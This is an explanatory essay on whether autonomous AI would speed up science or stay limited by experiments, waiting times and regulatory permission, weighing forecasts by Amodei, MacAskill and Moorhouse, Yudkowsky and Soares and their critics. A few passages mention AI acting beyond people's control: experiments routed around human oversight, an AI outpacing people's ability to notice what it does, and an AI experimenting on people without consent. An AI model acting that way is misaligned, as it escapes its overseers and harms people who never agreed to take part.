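# Whether autonomous AI would remove the institutional and physical bottlenecks that slow science

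## The claim and the terms it depends on

Artificial intelligence systems now search the literature, propose hypotheses, write analysis code and plan experiments, which until recently only trained people could do. Some AI developers expect later systems to carry out whole research programmes without human direction, making science advance many times faster. But much of research involves waiting for cells that take days to grow, patients who take months or years to respond to a treatment, and ethics committees and drug regulators that have procedures to follow. Researchers disagree about whether AI that acts on its own would remove these bottlenecks. A bottleneck is the step or input that limits the pace of the whole process, so that improving anything else helps little.

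Three positions on this question are common. The fast view is that sufficiently autonomous AI would remove or get around most bottlenecks within years. The binding-limits view is that the main limits lie outside the AI and would remain however autonomous it was. The task-share view is that acceleration varies by field, depending on how much of the research AI can do and how much the remaining steps slow the whole process.

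### From a proposed drug to a patient

Robin, an AI system from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse, has already identified a candidate treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. The biologist Ran Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that Robin and a similar system from Google DeepMind took only hours to do reading and data interpretation that would take a research team weeks or months.

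Suppose a system of this kind proposes a new compound today. Chemists first have to make it. Biologists add it to cells in a dish to see whether it has the intended effect and whether it kills the cells. Toxicologists then give it to animals, usually one rodent and one non-rodent species, to look for organ damage and determine a safe first dose for people. With those results, the developer asks a regulator (in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration) for permission to begin human trials, and an ethics committee reviews the plan.

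Trials before approval normally have three phases. In Phase I, a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can study its safety and find a tolerable dose. Phase II enrols up to several hundred patients who have the disease and gives a first indication of whether the drug works. Phase III compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients, enough to measure the benefit with some confidence and to catch less common side effects. The regulator then reviews the results and the manufacturing and decides whether to approve the drug. An insurer or a public health service decides whether to pay for it, a doctor has to prescribe it, and a patient has to agree to take it. The whole process commonly takes about a decade, and most drugs that enter Phase I never complete it.

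### The argument in premises

Someone who holds the fast view looks at this path and sees jobs that a better worker could do faster, or obstacles that a cleverer one could avoid. As an argument, the view has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Every bottleneck in science is either a task that someone performs or an obstacle that someone could get round.
2. A sufficiently autonomous AI could do either better than people can.
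3. So the pace of science depends on how autonomous the AI is.

Holders of the binding-limits view reject the first premise. They argue that waiting months for a laboratory mouse to grow old enough to show a disease is not a task, and that there is often no way to avoid the wait and still answer the same question. They say much the same about a regulator's consent. Holders of the task-share view dispute the second premise. They accept it for some tasks and reject it for others, and they expect the mix to differ between mathematics and oncology.

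Defenders of the fast view dispute the critics' assumption that an obstacle nobody has got round so far can never be got round. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter doubted that anyone could confidently rule out every way of speeding up or circumventing most of these bottlenecks once AI had put in many times more intellectual labour than civilisation has ever spent on any topic. This is a fair objection to the critics' confidence, but it does not show that such ways exist.

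The essay discussed there, Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, makes a weaker claim than the first premise. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expects other limits to hold intelligence back heavily at first. He expects intelligence to increasingly get around them later, though some limits will never disappear completely and physical laws will remain absolute. He still forecasts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

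The phrase "could get round" in the premises does not specify how long that would take. A cell model might replace an animal test, but researchers would first have to check the model against animals or people, which also takes time. A forecast of rapid progress therefore requires alternatives that are quick as well as possible. The phrase "sufficiently autonomous" is a bigger problem. If it means "autonomous enough to remove any bottleneck", the second premise is true by definition and gives no information about AI. If it means something more definite, there are at least three candidates.

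### Task autonomy, physical autonomy and authority

Task autonomy is the ability to plan and carry out long research projects without human direction. Physical autonomy is the ability to handle materials and build or run equipment without human hands. Authority is legal or social permission to act, for example to dose a patient, sign a contract or approve a drug.

A system can have much task autonomy and little physical autonomy. *Position* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls the two a "cognitive layer" and an "action layer" of science. The AI scientists it surveyed worked largely in virtual environments, while automated laboratories followed rigid workflows that people had set in advance. Robots had particular difficulty with transparent glassware and small volumes of liquid. *Scaling Laws in Scientific Discovery with AI and Robot Scientists* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported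 in April 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated a system that joined virtual and physical work across diverse fields as a human scientist does. Robin offers a small example of the gap between the two layers. According to a reader's comment under Blekhman's essay, the system proposed an experiment with primary retinal cells, which come directly from tissue, but the laboratory used a standard cell line because it was available and quicker.

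Amodei imagines a "virtual biologist" that controls laboratory robots or tells humans which experiments to run, as a senior scientist would tell graduate students. An AI with task autonomy might therefore do much of its research without physical autonomy, at least until it had more experiments than people could run.

Authority differs from ability because other people have to grant it. A surgeon who is better than every colleague in a foreign country still may not operate there without a licence. AI systems face a smaller version of this problem, since the paper on scaling laws lists journals that require a subscription or institutional credentials among the things that stop AI from doing research independently. A system able to understand every article could still lack permission to open it. Good performance may persuade people to grant authority sooner, but the decision remains theirs.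 Both 2025 papers grade autonomous research systems on scales that have no level for permission. The first scale runs from scripted automation to self-improving discovery, and the second from research without AI to machines that surpass human scientists.

What the argument proves depends on the meaning of "autonomous". If it refers only to task autonomy, the second premise is most plausible but covers only part of the path from compound to patient. The AI could design the Phase III trial but not start it. If "autonomous" also includes authority, the premise covers nearly everything except the waiting, but the argument then assumes that societies have already given the AI the permissions whose slowness was in question.

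Published evidence about current systems concerns task autonomy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, says that by the company's own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". This is a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Anthropic announced the same month that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, and that Anthropic found no measured part of the work in which Claude operated fully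 autonomously. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors in November that it had met a threshold in its safety policy that concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress. The company based this on what it expects from future models. It also judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to being able to substitute for all its research staff.

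These are mostly the companies' own figures. Anthropic built its index from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, provided an outside check in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a response included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised one of METR's conclusions as that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders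 can check little of the reasoning. A more basic limitation is that AI research takes place mainly on computers, where an experiment is a program and the result is ready when the program has run. Success at such work is weak evidence of how a system would fare with mice, patients and a drug regulator.

### Work, time and permission

Developing a new drug involves three kinds of obstacles: work someone has to do, time that must pass, and permission someone has to give. Most steps contain more than one.

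| Step | Work | Time that must pass | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell tests | Make the compound, run the test, analyse the data | Cells grow and react | Biosafety clearance for some materials |
| Animal tests | Dose the animals, examine their tissue | Harm or benefit develops | Animal-care committee |
| Phases I to III | Recruit and treat participants, analyse the results | The body responds and the disease runs its course | Regulator, ethics committee, each participant |
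| Approval | Assemble and check the evidence | None in principle | Regulator |
| Payment and prescription | Estimate costs and benefits | None in principle | Insurer or health service, doctor, patient |

Task autonomy and physical autonomy affect the time spent on work. Authority, if people granted it to an AI, would affect the time spent getting permission. Autonomy doesn't speed up physical processes such as cell division, so an AI could shorten the wait for them only indirectly, by finding another experiment that answers the same question sooner or by making the experiment unnecessary.

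Sorting real delays into these columns takes some care. A queue for a shared instrument is a shortage of capacity, even though it feels like waiting, because a second instrument would end it. Blekhman puts the time from submitting a grant proposal to receiving the money at 12 to 18 months. Some of that is reviewers' reading, which AI might do faster, and some is a committee's decision about money, which is permission. Recruiting patients for a trial involves all three kinds of delay, since staff must find the patients, suitable patients turn up slowly when a condition is rare, and each patient must consent.

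Blekhman also describes Capable, a San Francisco startup that tried to reduce several kinds of delay together. It announced a laboratory that goes from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the laboratory's six modules, drug design, consisted of AI. The company had also built its own animal facility, kept veterinarians on standby and obtained approval for its protocols in advance. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from reorganising the laboratory and not from the AI. The example supports him on work and permission, where having staff ready and approvals in place removed much of the delay. The laboratory does not shorten biological time, because a result obtained within 24 hours can concern only effects that appear within 24 hours.

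### Latency, throughput and serial dependence

Latency is the time from the start of an experiment to its result. Throughput is the number of experiments a laboratory completes in a given period. A laboratory that runs a hundred month-long experiments side by side has a latency of one month and a throughput of a hundred a month. If it doubles its equipment and staff, it doubles its throughput, but each result still takes a month.

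How much this matters depends on serial dependence, which means needing the result of one experiment to design the next. A project with *n* experiments that must run one after another, each with latency *L*, takes at least *n* × *L*, however large the laboratory.

Researchers can sometimes use higher throughput to reduce serial dependence. Suppose they want to find the lowest effective dose among 1,024 possible doses and know that the highest one works. Each test takes a month. If they test one dose at a time and halve the remaining range with each result, they need ten tests and ten months. If they test 31 doses at once, each round cuts the range to 1/32 of its previous size, so they finish in two months but run 62 tests. Testing every dose at once takes one month, and more tests can't shorten that because each test takes a month.

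Other kinds of dependence are harder to remove. Nobody can study how to block an enzyme before someone has discovered it. Amodei grants that some discoveries supply the tools for later ones, but thinks many of the important ones in biology, perhaps most, are independent enough to pursue in parallel. He also thinks experiments and hardware design need an "irreducible" number of repetitions, each of which takes time, so he is very sceptical that a century's progress could happen in a single year.

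### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up a program only as far as the parts that cannot run in parallel allow. The arithmetic, which now carries his name, applies to any process that consists of successive steps. Let *p* be the share of the original duration that an improvement affects, and *s* the factor by which it speeds up that share. The unaffected share, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before, and the affected share shrinks to *p*/*s*. Hence:

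speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose that in a ten-year project, people spend four years thinking and organising and six years waiting for results. If AI does the thinking and organising ten times faster, the project takes 6.4 years, a speed-up of 1.56. If AI does them instantly, the project still takes six years, a speed-up of 1.67, so the first factor of ten provides almost all of the gain. Blekhman uses an assumed figure, not a measured one, in which reading and hypothesis-building make up 5 percent of a project. Doing them a hundred times faster would then shorten the project by less than 5 percent.

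The same thing happens even in AI research, which involves no biology. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck as Claude produced more of Anthropic's code, and that the company cited Amdahl's law.

Even with infinitely fast thought, each of the ten-year projects would still take six years. Running a hundred of them side by side would produce a hundred results instead of one, which may be worth a great deal to patients, but none would arrive sooner. AI could also choose better projects. If two drug candidates in ten succeeded instead of one, the number of new drugs would double without any trial getting shorter. The fast view is partly a claim about how many good projects finish, which Amdahl's law doesn't measure because it covers only how long a project takes.

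To speed up a single project tenfold, though, AI would have to affect at least nine tenths of the original duration, even with infinite *s*. In the example, it would have to eliminate at least five of the six years of waiting. The formula takes *p* as given, and most of the disagreement is about *p*. Blekhman includes the tasks that AI performs today, while Amodei also includes the waiting that better experiments, larger effects and reformed trials might one day save.

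## The case that autonomous AI would remove the bottlenecks

Amodei thinks AI might reduce some of the waiting because he imagines a virtual biologist that would do nearly everything biologists do, including designing experiments and inventing new ways to measure things. It could therefore change how data are produced. He writes that many biologists expect AI to analyse their data better but not to give them more or better data, and he thinks they have the wrong kind of system in mind.

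Three other defences of the fast view also assume an AI that acts like a researcher or an entrepreneur. They differ on which bottlenecks it would remove and how soon.

### Amodei's compressed century

The forecast period begins when "powerful AI" arrives. Amodei defined this in 2024, and again in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), as AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, completes tasks of days or weeks on its own, and runs in millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, so it depends on existing machines and willing people to act in the physical world, and the definition gives it no authority.

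Economists ask how much an extra worker adds when the number of machines stays the same. Amodei wants to ask how much extra intelligence adds when everything else stays the same, which he calls the marginal returns to intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring pilots. He names five factors that can hold intelligence back in this way:

- **The speed of the physical world.** Experiments on cells, animals and people all involve waiting.
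- **Data.** Biologists have plenty of measurements, but few that isolate one effect from the thousands of other things happening in a cell.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only ten days.
- **Human constraints.** These include the legal requirements on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments. An AI with the right values, Amodei adds, would not want to break laws or harm people to get past them.
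- **Physical laws.** He regards these as absolute.

Amodei writes that intelligence "increasingly routes around" the other limits, although they "never fully dissolve". An AI that at first has to wait for animal experiments might later learn the same things from cells in a dish, or design an instrument to collect the missing data. It might also improve the clinical trial system, or help create jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. Some delays might remain. Amodei thinks AI might double human lifespan within the forecast period, but he concedes that nobody might know this by then because the studies would still be running.

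He argues from the history of biology that such detours could come quickly. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress. Many of these discoveries are tools for measuring living systems or changing them precisely, such as CRISPR, which edits genes, and optogenetics, which controls nerve cells with light. He believes that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. The same researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Successful projects often began small, and people did not think them promising, so money does not seem to have been the main constraint. Some discoveries could also have come much earlier. Scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes.

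These facts fit other explanations too. A scientist who has made one major discovery attracts money, equipment and gifted students, which help with the next. Researchers described CRISPR's repeated DNA sequences in 1987 without knowing what they did. In 2005 several groups compared the sequences with databases and inferred that they might protect bacteria against viruses. An experiment confirmed this in 2007, and the gene-editing tool followed in 2012. The 2005 inference supports Amodei, since it took only thought and existing data. But it depended on the databases containing enough viral sequences, and somebody still had to run the experiments that followed. A brilliant reader could have shortened the 25 years, though it is hard to say by how much.

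The forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress comes from multiplying 5 to 10 years by ten times the usual rate. It assumes that the rest of biology speeds up along with the major discoveries, and Amodei says that everything else mostly follows from them. If the discoveries accounted for half of progress and the other half kept its old pace, the overall rate would be 5.5 times the usual one, and the same period would bring about 28 to 55 years of progress.

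He doubts that a century's progress could fit into one year, but he is open to 1,000 years' progress in 5 to 10. The longer period leaves time for the delay at the start, even though 1,000 years in ten also averages a century per year. If every research programme needed four successive year-long experiments, a million programmes running side by side would all finish at the end of the fourth year and none earlier. A century of progress in a single year would leave no time for repeated attempts, so the animal experiments and the designs for new microscopes would have to succeed the first time. Five to 10 years would allow a few attempts, even with clinical trials that he estimates would make the path of a very effective drug about a year long.

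Some readers of Amodei on LessWrong find this too cautious. One objects that AI would not stop improving once it was slightly better than the best people. If AI beat top experts in 2027 and people then moved as fast as possible, this commenter would expect energy production to grow more than ten-billion-fold by 2035. With that much energy and far better computers, the commenter argues, scientists could simply calculate many things they can't calculate now. Amodei anticipated part of this objection in a footnote. He agrees that AI will probably build smarter AI, but expects this to matter less for science than one might imagine, because factors other than intelligence will increasingly limit progress. The two forecasts differ mainly on how fast the returns to intelligence fall, which neither he nor the commenter has measured.

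In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026. In his 2026 essay he wrote that it could be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further, and that AI might be building its own successors without help within the same one or two years. An earlier arrival would bring the whole forecast forward, but it would not increase the predicted pace of progress in biology after that.

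### Progress as an average across fields

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also forecast a century of progress in a decade, but for technology as a whole. They start from human research effort, which grows by about 4 percent a year. They measure AI research effort by the number of people needed to do the same work, and on their figures from March 2025 it grows at least 25-fold a year. Each year the same hardware can run about 10 times as many copies of a model of a given ability, and the amount of hardware grows about 2.5-fold. This growth hardly affects the total while AI does only a little of the world's research. Once AI does as much as people do, which they think likely within two decades, total research effort would grow almost as fast as AI's effort.

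More research effort does not bring progress in proportion. As a field advances, the easy discoveries run out and each further step takes more work. Researchers working at the same time also duplicate each other's efforts. Economists who model this usually write something like:

pace of progress = *k* × *R*ᵃ / *A*ᵇ

Here *R* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology, and *k* is a constant. The exponent *b* describes how quickly discoveries become harder, and *a* is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way. Using a model of this type, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow at least 600-fold, which they later round to 1,000.

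A simplified calculation gives a figure of similar size. Suppose research effort must grow 4 percent a year to keep progress steady. After a century, effort would be about 50 times today's. To reach the same level of technology in ten years, researchers would have to advance ten times as fast, so by the end they would need about 500 times today's effort. That assumes *a* = 1. If *a* were one half, going ten times as fast would take 100 times the effort, so they would need about 5,000 times today's effort.

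None of this yet includes experiments, laboratory equipment or physical labour. To allow for them, the authors multiply the requirement by ten. They then compare it with the growth they expect in AI research effort during the decade after AI matches human researchers:

| Quantity | Growth over the decade |
|---|---|
| Needed, if thought were the only input | about 1,000-fold |
| Needed, with the allowance for physical limits | 10,000-fold |
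| Expected, conservative case, in the calculation | 10 million-fold |
| Expected, conservative case, in the closing argument | 10 billion-fold |
| Expected, aggressive case | 100 trillion-fold |

The two conservative figures conflict. The smaller one follows from the calculation's assumption of roughly fivefold growth each year, which gives about ten million over ten years. It is still a thousand times the requirement.

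Whether this surplus matters depends on how thought and experiments combine. Suppose effective research equals thoughtʷ × experiments¹⁻ʷ, where *w* is the weight of thought, and the number and quality of experiments stay the same. For effective research to rise a thousandfold, thought must then rise by a factor of 1,000 to the power 1/*w*. If *w* is three quarters, that factor is 10,000, the figure MacAskill and Moorhouse use. If *w* is one half, it is a million, which their conservative case still covers, so this formula leaves them a lot of room for error.

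But the formula, unlike Amdahl's law, lets enough thought make up for any shortage of experiments. Under that law, if a fifth of a field's research time is waiting that thought cannot shorten, and the waiting comes between steps that depend on each other, the field can move at most five times as fast, whether research effort grows 10,000-fold or 100 trillion-fold. A tenfold allowance can therefore represent a limit that makes thought less productive, but not one that no amount of thought can relax. The paper itself describes a shortage of physical labour as a drag that would increase as cognitive labour grew, which suggests that a constant factor is the wrong tool.

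MacAskill and Moorhouse have a better answer to this problem than the sheer amount of research effort AI would supply. They argue that with so much effort available, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. People would also have strong reasons to invest in equipment and to move human workers into running experiments until robots could take over. If that worked, labs could run more experiments.

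Information theory gives some idea of how much choosing experiments carefully can help. An experiment with two possible outcomes gives at most one bit of information, and only if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. Researchers who were already 99 percent sure of the result learn about 0.08 bits on average, so they could learn twelve times as much in the same time by choosing a better experiment. Further thought would not raise the one-bit maximum, but an instrument that measured thousands of things at once might.

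Proponents argue that fields whose bottlenecks remain would not cap overall progress, because overall progress is an average across fields. Even with no progress in medicine or high-energy particle physics, there could still be a century's worth in a decade if mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and simulation-heavy fields such as computational biology moved fast enough. The arithmetic is correct. If fields that normally contribute half of all progress stood still, the other half would have to move at twenty times its usual pace. But this changes what the forecast promises, since a patient waiting for a treatment would gain little from a century's progress in mathematics, and an engineer who needs a new material might have simulations but not yet the measurements needed to check them.

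MacAskill and Moorhouse are optimistic about research, but they do not predict that slow institutions will speed up, and they worry that politics will not keep up. They compare the coming decade to a century of ordinary technological change in which people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They expect human brains and institutional schedules to hold back good decisions, and they recommend, among other things, removing bureaucratic rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use advanced AI.

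### Six ways to replace experiments with thought

The claim that thinking can ease the limits imposed by experiments is central to *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction. If AI had to wait years for experimental results, people might have years to notice what it was doing, so the question matters to Yudkowsky and Soares apart from any bearing it has on new medicines.

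They begin by conceding the main point of Amdahl's law: a car gets a shopper to the store faster than a horse, but choosing the groceries takes as long as before. A civilisation that thought a thousand times faster than people would likewise have to wait for some of its experiments. But its members could spend the wait looking for ways to need fewer of them, or to run them faster. Yudkowsky and Soares name six:

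1. **Use old observations.** More thought may reveal that existing data already contain the answer. They compare this with AI systems that learn to control robots, sometimes entirely in simulation.
2. **Find a faster test** that is about as reliable as the slow one.
3. **Run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel.** If one test gives the right answer 70 percent of the time, the majority verdict of 25 such tests is right about 98 percent of the time, provided that their errors are independent.
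4. **Combine several experiments** and untangle the results afterwards. A biologist can vary seven ingredients at once across eight cell cultures and still work out the effect of each, as long as the ingredients do not interact.
5. **Build something that runs experiments faster.** Instead of ordering many drugs from a laboratory one by one, an AI might order a single bacterium with the genes to make them all. It might even design bacteria that respond to radio signals, so that it could send them instructions without waiting for people.
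6. **Prepare for every likely answer.** An AI could take its ten best guesses, build a device that works whichever is true, and skip the test.

Scientists and engineers already do most of these things, which makes the list more credible. The suggestions help with different parts of the delay. A faster test or faster equipment reduces latency. Running or combining many tests uses throughput to reduce the number of successive rounds. Only reasoning from old data and preparing for every answer avoid the experiment altogether, and preparing for every answer works only if the right answer is among the guesses. The list is too general to show whether these methods would work for a disease that takes years to develop.

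An AI that thought 10,000 times faster than people would have strong reasons to reduce its dependence on slow experiments, since it could do more than 800 years of human thinking during a month-long experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people also change their methods when experiments are expensive. Software engineers release imperfect programs and fix them later because changes cost little. Space probe designers spend years getting the design right, fit in as many instruments as they can, and make the equipment flexible enough to run experiments nobody had thought of at launch.

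The Human Genome Project is the argument's main example of people attacking a bottleneck. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the final two years with improved methods and equipment. That late surge supports the argument, because better tools removed much of the original constraint. The overall gain was more modest, since finishing in 13 years instead of 15 is a speed-up of about 15 percent. Sequencing was also largely a problem of throughput, so more and better machines could speed it up, and researchers didn't have to wait for patients to fall ill.

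Yudkowsky and Soares's other main case is Einstein's general theory of relativity. They say that it took eight years to test the theory on new data, the bending of starlight measured during the solar eclipse of 1919, but that the wait did not hold up science. In their view, careful thinkers could already tell that the theory was right because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory did not. But in 1911, eight years before the eclipse, Einstein had not finished the theory, and his prediction gave only half the correct bending. He reached the right value in 1915 by reasoning, without a new eclipse, which is a good example of what Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. However, an AI confident enough to skip the test in 1911 would have been wrong by a factor of two.

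Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the need for experiments may still constrain AI, but much less than people tend to assume, though they give no figure. Their argument is strongest against anyone who expects an AI to sit idle during an experiment. It is little help in estimating how long progress in a given field would take once the AI had tried everything on the list.

### AI as a new population

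The arguments so far treat AI as a large number of very fast researchers. Byrnes (2025), in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, suggests thinking of it as more like a new population. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can autonomously do what ambitious adults do, including founding and running companies, conducting research, learning new skills and operating unfamiliar robots by remote control after very little practice. He stresses that no such system exists yet.

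Economics textbooks divide the inputs to production into labour, which people supply, and capital, such as machines and buildings. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks these words carry hidden assumptions. Someone who classifies AGI as capital because it isn't human is likely to imagine a machine that does nothing until a person finds a use for it. In the comments on the LessWrong version of his post, *Four ways learning Econ makes people dumber re future AI*, a professor of economics agrees that colleagues typically assume, without noticing, that AI is a tool that people use.

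In the same discussion, Byrnes compares adding AGIs to an economy with human population growth. When a population grows through births or immigration, demand for almost every product rises, and so does production. Most products also become cheaper as producers gain experience, work on a larger scale and do more research. He suggests the same would happen with AGIs, even if they didn't want films or fast cars. They could want to complete ambitious projects that people had given them, such as finding cures for cancer, and could earn money and acquire skills for that purpose.

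This means we can infer little about how AGIs would organise research from how people organise it today. Counting only the tasks that AI could do in an ordinary laboratory would have missed most of what the startup Capable gained by reorganising its own. In Byrnes's view, AGIs would notice such opportunities, raise the money and found companies to pursue them. If so, a forecast that gives AI a fixed list of tasks and leaves everything else unchanged omits AI's most important ability.

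This is a good objection to treating AI as just a better scientific instrument. But adding people does not shorten a five-year trial, and immigrants still need permission to practise medicine or open a laboratory. Byrnes's definition of AGI covers only its abilities, not its authority to act.

Some economists have gone beyond the view he criticises. One commenter on the post points to a growing group who study transformative AI, and thinks the real disagreement is over whether superintelligence is plausible within the next decade. Restrepo (2025), a Yale economist writing for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference volume, assumes that AGI makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from supplementary work, which is not. In his model, the economy automates all bottleneck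 work as computing power expands, and growth in computing power then drives growth in output. Some supplementary work may remain for people.

That is about as radical as Byrnes could ask for. It also depends on the premise that every bottleneck is a kind of work, which people who hold the binding-limits view reject. Automating every job in a cancer clinic would not shorten the months it takes to see whether a tumour returns.

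### Where Amodei stands apart

All four arguments rest on the belief that a capable agent treats a bottleneck as a problem to solve. This gives good reason to doubt any forecast that assumes the share of a research project spent waiting will stay the same. How far that share would fall is much less certain. Yudkowsky and Soares do not estimate it, and Byrnes is mainly concerned with what kind of thing AGI would be.

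Amodei predicts a rate of progress for one field, medicine, and explains why that rate has a ceiling. This makes his forecast easier to prove wrong than the others. If medicine made no progress in the ten years after powerful AI arrived while mathematics advanced rapidly, his prediction would fail, but MacAskill and Moorhouse's might still come true. He also expects each further gain in intelligence to add less than the one before, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse think a large enough surplus of research effort would make up for the physical limits.

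He also treats permission differently. He thinks the pace he describes is probably close to the most that society can absorb without extreme turbulence, and his AI obeys the law. An AI willing to experiment on people without their consent could avoid some of the delays in his forecast. His virtual biologist could argue for a faster ethics review, but if the committee said no, the biologist would have to look for another way to answer the question.

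## The case that the limits hold however independent the AI is

People who hold the binding-limits view think much of research faces limits like the ethics committee's refusal, which no amount of skill could overrule. Even if an AI did every task in a project instantly and without mistakes, the project would still take time.

Even an autonomous AI would spend part of its research time waiting for results. A surgeon who wants to know how many patients survive for five years after an operation has to wait five years. Researchers could measure survival after one year instead, but they would need evidence that one-year survival predicts five-year survival.

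Even a fully independent AI would have to wait for permission to run some experiments. The Food and Drug Administration normally has 30 days to object before a company may start testing a new drug on people, and using AI to write the application faster does not shorten that period. The agency could use AI to review applications faster, and it may clear a trial early. But the company's AI cannot make the decision, because the review would no longer be a check on companies if they could approve their own trials.

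Someone can accept this argument and still expect AI to outdo every living scientist. But the argument shows only that some of the time research takes will remain, not how much. If a ten-year project shrank to the one year that nobody could remove, the binding-limits view would be right about that year, but the project would still be ten times faster, as the fast view predicts.

### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

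Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made an early version of the argument in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium. He was answering people who expected a "Singularity", in which AI smarter than humans designs still smarter AI and soon solves every technical problem. In one scenario he quoted, such an AI works out protein folding in a few hours and emails orders to a dozen online laboratories. Two days later it receives proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny device for building more advanced devices. Kelly called the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism", and he thought people who held it were confusing intelligence with work.

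Kelly argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Nobody could discover how the human body works just by reading everything ever written about it, because much of the necessary data does not exist yet. Experiments on living things take "calendar time", and a cell's metabolism cannot be sped up. Kelly also anticipated the reply that an AI could simulate a cell at high speed, but somebody would still have to check the simulation against real cells, which change at their own rate.

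These are good reasons not to expect a cure for ageing within days of a breakthrough in AI, but they are weaker against a forecast measured in years. Kelly himself expected AI to speed up discovery, and hoped it would do so significantly. He did not estimate how much calendar time would slow it. Amodei's forecast already allows several years for repeated experiments.

One step in the scenario Kelly mocked has since largely happened. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the shapes of many proteins by computation alone. It learned to do this from a large collection of structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so the example gives some support to each side.

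### Speed limits from invention to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal over several decades. They expect a speed limit at each of three stages. Invention produces AI methods, such as large language models, innovation turns those methods into useful products, and diffusion is the wider social process by which people and organisations adopt the products.

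The limit on invention is partly social. Researchers crowd around popular ideas, as they did during the decades when most neglected neural networks. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of over a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble gaining attention in fields that publish more papers. If AI multiplied the number of papers, this problem might get worse. But the study concerned human readers, and AI systems that read everything might not share their habit of citing papers that are already widely cited.

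On innovation, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars. Both improved through a loop in which better performance produced better data, which improved performance. The cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely put many more of them on the road until the previous version had proved safe. Drug trials grow from phase to phase in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor see "hard limits" wherever new knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations, from drug testing to economic policy, because such experiments can do harm.

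*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues that nothing about driving itself requires twenty years, since teenagers learn it in a few months. Self-driving cars took longer because AI needed far more examples than a person does. The paper comes from critics at the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes very rapid AI progress. They think the claim that such loops take decades assumes that AI will always need as much data as it does now, or at least will never need less than people do, and they see no reason to believe that.

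Showing that something is safe is a different problem from learning a skill. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in a thousand, a trial that gives it to 300 people has about a 26 percent chance of including at least one case. With 3,000 people, the chance is about 95 percent. A cleverer analyst could learn more from each case, but only after it occurs. An AI might predict the danger from the drug's chemistry, but a regulator could not rely on such predictions until somebody had shown that they were accurate.

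New technology also takes time to come into effective use. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners rebuilt them around production lines. In medicine, the software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in testing had relied partly on doctors already suspecting an infection.

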